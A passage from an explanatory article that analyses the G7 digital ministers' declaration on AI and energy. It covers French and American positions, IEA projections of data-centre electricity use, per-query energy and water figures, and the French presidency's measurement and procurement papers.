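| Metals and electronic waste | Counted, with devices lasting longer | "Circularity", meaning reuse and recycling | "Natural resources" in general |
| Measurement | Shared methods covering the full life cycle | Voluntary initiatives | Voluntary sharing of knowledge |

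France also lost the argument over how to frame the problem. The press kit presents digital technology as a pressure on natural resources. The ministers acknowledge this briefly but say more about the opposite danger, that unreliable power and scarce resources could slow the growth of AI. They write that AI will strain the grids "at current energy production levels", which suggests that the remedy is to produce more energy. Their firmest promise in the passage is that they are "committed to powering AI now and in the future". On the environment, they will only "strive" to find and support solutions that "mitigate negative externalities". An externality is a cost that falls on outsiders, such as pollution from a power station, so governments could read the phrase as including emissions but don't have to.

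The ministers want energy that is "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable", a list they took from the Work Plan. The word "durable" may have helped both sides. In English it is an odd way to describe energy and suggests equipment that lasts, but in French *durable* is also the usual word for "sustainable". In Agence Europe's translated report, the ministers call for "sustainable" energy.

The published text has two stray square brackets, one after "reliability and resilience" and one after "affordable". Both also appear in the PDF of the declaration on the Japanese government's website, so they are not a website's typing error. If they are left over from a draft, the members were probably still arguing late in the negotiations about how to describe energy systems. A word like "clean" or "sustainable" would have fitted in either place, but no published draft shows whether anyone proposed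 one.

### Was American recognition "a huge step"?

The result fell short of French aims, but Le Hénanff called the American attitude constructive. She said it was "a huge step" that the United States had agreed the subject needed discussing, which it had not when the talks began. Boursorama quotes her as saying that it would have been "very ambitious" to expect precise, strong action from the Americans.

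The AFP story in Dawn was more critical, saying the ministers "only nodded" to AI's energy impact. That seems right, because the meeting left follow-up work only for people already running voluntary projects. A company could double its data centres' water use the following year and publish nothing about it without contravening the Declaration.

The step looks even smaller when compared with the Work Plan. G7 leaders had started that work at their June 2025 summit in Canada, where they promised to support innovations that make AI models more energy-efficient, according to heise online's *Summit declaration*. In the plan, the G7 (2025) energy ministers committed to work on eight points, including power supply, AI for energy research, training for energy workers and better measurement of what AI consumes. They also wanted to share ways of reusing materials in data centres to "mitigate negative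 externalities and generate benefits for people and preserve our natural resources". Seven months later, the digital ministers repeated that phrase almost word for word but left out the reference to data centres.

The United States had therefore already agreed to most of what France obtained. Le Hénanff's claim is still defensible if it refers only to the digital ministers' talks, where the American delegation had apparently refused at first to discuss the subject. Preserving an existing commitment despite that resistance has some value, even though the commitment isn't new.

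### How much electricity do data centres use?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, somewhat more than all of France. Their consumption rose 17% from 2024, and that of AI-focused data centres rose 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In April 2026 the agency expected the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. By November its projection was 1,000 TWh, with AI-optimised facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the growth in consumption, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports. Consumption would have to grow by about 16% a year to reach that level, slightly slower than in 2025.

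The IEA also expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. If electricity use doubles over the same period, emissions per unit of electricity would fall by 15%. The sources of power vary a lot:

- in the United States, gas is expected to supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in 2030
- in China, coal is expected to supply about half
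- in the EU, renewables are expected to supply nearly 70% of the electricity for data centres

Even so, data centres would cause only about 2% of the world power sector's emissions in 2035, according to the IEA's April figures. The strain on some local grids is much greater. Developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids there can currently support, though the IEA does not expect them to build all of it.

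### The case for putting supply first

No American official seems to have explained the "red line" in public, but the reasoning is fairly clear from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promised to reject "radical climate dogma" and build power plants and data centres quickly. On this view, the countries that can power AI will lead in it. If supply falls short, households pay more for electricity and companies build their data centres elsewhere, possibly in a country with dirtier power.

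An electricity shortage is a real concern. American electricity use will grow by more than 420 TWh in five years, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. That is nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) says that data centres will cause about half of American demand growth this decade, and that the administration has pushed to keep coal plants open to meet the growing demand.

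Other findings from the IEA support the American case. The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year without any G7 target, and companies that pay for their own electricity have a financial reason to keep reducing it. Where a grid has spare capacity, a new data centre can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs. AI could also save energy elsewhere, up to 3% of global consumption by 2035, if industries overcome the barriers to using it.

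A company's electricity bill doesn't include the damage from emissions, and its water bill may not include the harm to a town whose wells run low. Greater efficiency has not reduced total consumption, because people have used the savings to do more with AI. New supply can also be slow to build. Some American developers plan to avoid the queue for grid connections by generating power from gas on site. To keep the power reliable, they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, so a 100-megawatt centre needs 130 to 170 megawatts of generators at a time when gas turbines are scarce.

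France's request for shared measurements was also compatible with putting energy supply first. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose more about their energy use, partly because grid operators need better forecasts. If a utility builds a power plant for a data centre that then runs half empty, the utility's other customers may have to pay for the plant. A government that cared only about cheap and plentiful electricity would therefore have good reason to want the figures. This makes the American position harder to defend on measurement than on targets.

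France had its own commercial interest in the subject. Most French electricity is nuclear, and each unit generated in France causes less than a tenth of the emissions of the American average, so any comparison of carbon footprints would favour data centres in France. President Macron made this sales pitch at the 2025 summit, answering Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug".

### How much energy and water does one query use?

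A simple text query uses very little of either, but the published figures are hard to compare. Google, OpenAI and Mistral all released numbers in the summer of 2025:

| Figure | What it includes | Energy | Emissions | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | AI chips, other hardware, idle machines and cooling | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 ml |
| Google, the same prompt counted narrowly | Mainly the active AI chips | 0.10 Wh | 0.02 g | 0.12 ml |
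| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | Not explained | 0.34 Wh | Not given | 0.32 ml |
| Mistral, answer of about a page from its Large 2 model | Life-cycle assessment, without the user's device | Not given | 1.14 g | 45 ml |

Mistral's water figure is more than 170 times Google's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Google counted only the water its data centres use directly, mostly for cooling, while a life-cycle assessment also covers water used further up the supply chain, for example to generate electricity. Google also reduced its emissions figure by counting its purchases of clean energy. The answers probably differed in length too. In Google's two rows, the wider counting method alone more than doubles the energy figure for the same prompt.

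A median can also hide heavy use. The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. Suppose a user makes nine requests that take 0.24 Wh each and then gives an AI agent a job that takes 1,000 times as much. The median request still uses 0.24 Wh, but the average is about 24 Wh. If everyone replaced ordinary internet searches with simple AI queries, those queries would use less than 1% of the energy data centres consume now. A campaign against short chatbot questions would therefore achieve very little, since agents and video matter far more.

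The 2025 figures are already out of date because the models and hardware have changed, and companies have little obligation to publish updated figures. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) compares rules in eleven jurisdictions and finds that transparency has declined while use has grown. Most governments regulate data centres rather than AI models, and few outside the EU require disclosure of AI's energy use specifically. Even the EU's AI Act mainly requires developers to report a model's energy consumption to regulators, not to the public.

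### Where does the rise from 4% to 7% come from?

France's press kit says, without giving a source, that the digital sector causes about 4% of global greenhouse gas emissions and will cause 7% by 2040. The second figure closely matches a 2020 report by a French Senate committee, which projected that the sector's share of France's own emissions would rise from 2% in 2019 to nearly 7% in 2040. The 4% resembles older estimates of the global share by two French groups, the Shift Project and GreenIT.fr. The press kit probably combines a global estimate for today with a national forecast for 2040. If so, the two figures can't be compared to show an increase.

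The starting figure is also at the high end. A 2021 research review by Freitag and colleagues put the global share at 2.1% to 3.9%, while the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, later estimated it at a minimum of 1.7%.

The 7% seems high when compared roughly with the IEA's projections. At today's level of global emissions, 7% would be nearly 4 billion tonnes a year. The IEA expects electricity for data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, less than a tenth of that. Phones, computers, televisions, networks and the manufacture of all this equipment would have to account for the rest, which seems unlikely.

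The kit's claim that making equipment accounts for nearly 80% of the footprint also seems to be based on French data. It matches a study of France in 2020 by the environment agency, ADEME, and the telecoms regulator, Arcep. ADEME has since counted the foreign data centres that serve French users, which raised data centres' share of the footprint from 16% to 46%. Manufacturing still matters a great deal, which supports France's wish to look at the full life cycle. A text about electricity grids leaves out the mining of the metals in a phone and the phone's disposal.

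### What is in the papers the ministers noted?

France could publish material under its own name that it could not get into the Declaration. The French G7 Presidency's list of 32 practices uses the words "water", "carbon" and "climate", and it includes binding measures. For instance, France offers data-centre operators a lower electricity tax if they meet conditions on resource efficiency. Le Hénanff probably had this leverage in mind when mentioning energy taxation after the meeting. Other entries describe rules that require data centres to report their energy and water use, and a limit on the "power usage effectiveness" of new ones. This is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the amount that reaches its computers, so a limit of 1.3 allows 30% extra for cooling and other needs. The ratio does not measure whether the computers are running a wasteful model.

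The list has no entry from the US government. The American examples come from academics, Nvidia and Salesforce. France says it collected the practices in March and April 2025, which is probably an error for 2026, the year of its G7 presidency.

The G7 French Presidency's overview of ways to measure AI's energy and resource use compares 13 standards, tools and company reports. It shows whether each covers training, everyday use or both, and which resources each counts. A ministry buying an AI system could use it to see why Google's and Mistral's numbers don't match. But the overview contains no results, and Google and Mistral are the only developers listed as reporting on their own models. It also needed another check, because the resources column lists accuracy, error rates and bias for one international standard. The overview doesn't recommend any of the 13 methods. A recommendation would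 have been more useful than another inventory, because the ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025) had already pointed out gaps and inconsistencies in how people assess AI's impact.

Inria deals with energy most directly, in its paper on AI agents. An agent may call a model many times to complete one job, and several agents working together multiply the calls. If five agents each write a draft and then review the other four, they make 25 calls where a single chatbot would make one. Agents can also get stuck in a loop and keep using power without producing anything. Inria advises companies to test energy use before deployment, set clear rules for when an agent must stop, and choose the smallest model that does the job well.

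Inria's sixth recommendation is an energy score based on common benchmarks, so that developers and customers can compare models and combinations of agents. The score would protect trade secrets, but someone would have to audit it. This is the closest the G7 papers come to the shared measurement France wanted. The overview includes a voluntary project by Salesforce, Hugging Face, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University that already compares models' energy use on set tasks and hardware. The audit would be the main addition, and the part companies are most likely to resist.

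The fourth paper, the OECD's work on public procurement, may have lost its environmental emphasis during the talks. The ministers describe it as work on the "strategic role" of procurement in public-sector AI, but the name of the file they link to mentions guidelines for "efficient AI systems".

Some of this work has continued since the ministers met. The full version of the agents paper is dated June 2026, and Inria (2026) was promoting it in late July. France plans to update the measurement overview by adding new initiatives to the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools. It can keep doing this under the American presidency without another negotiation. But by early December the G7 did not appear to have chosen a common method or taken up the energy score.
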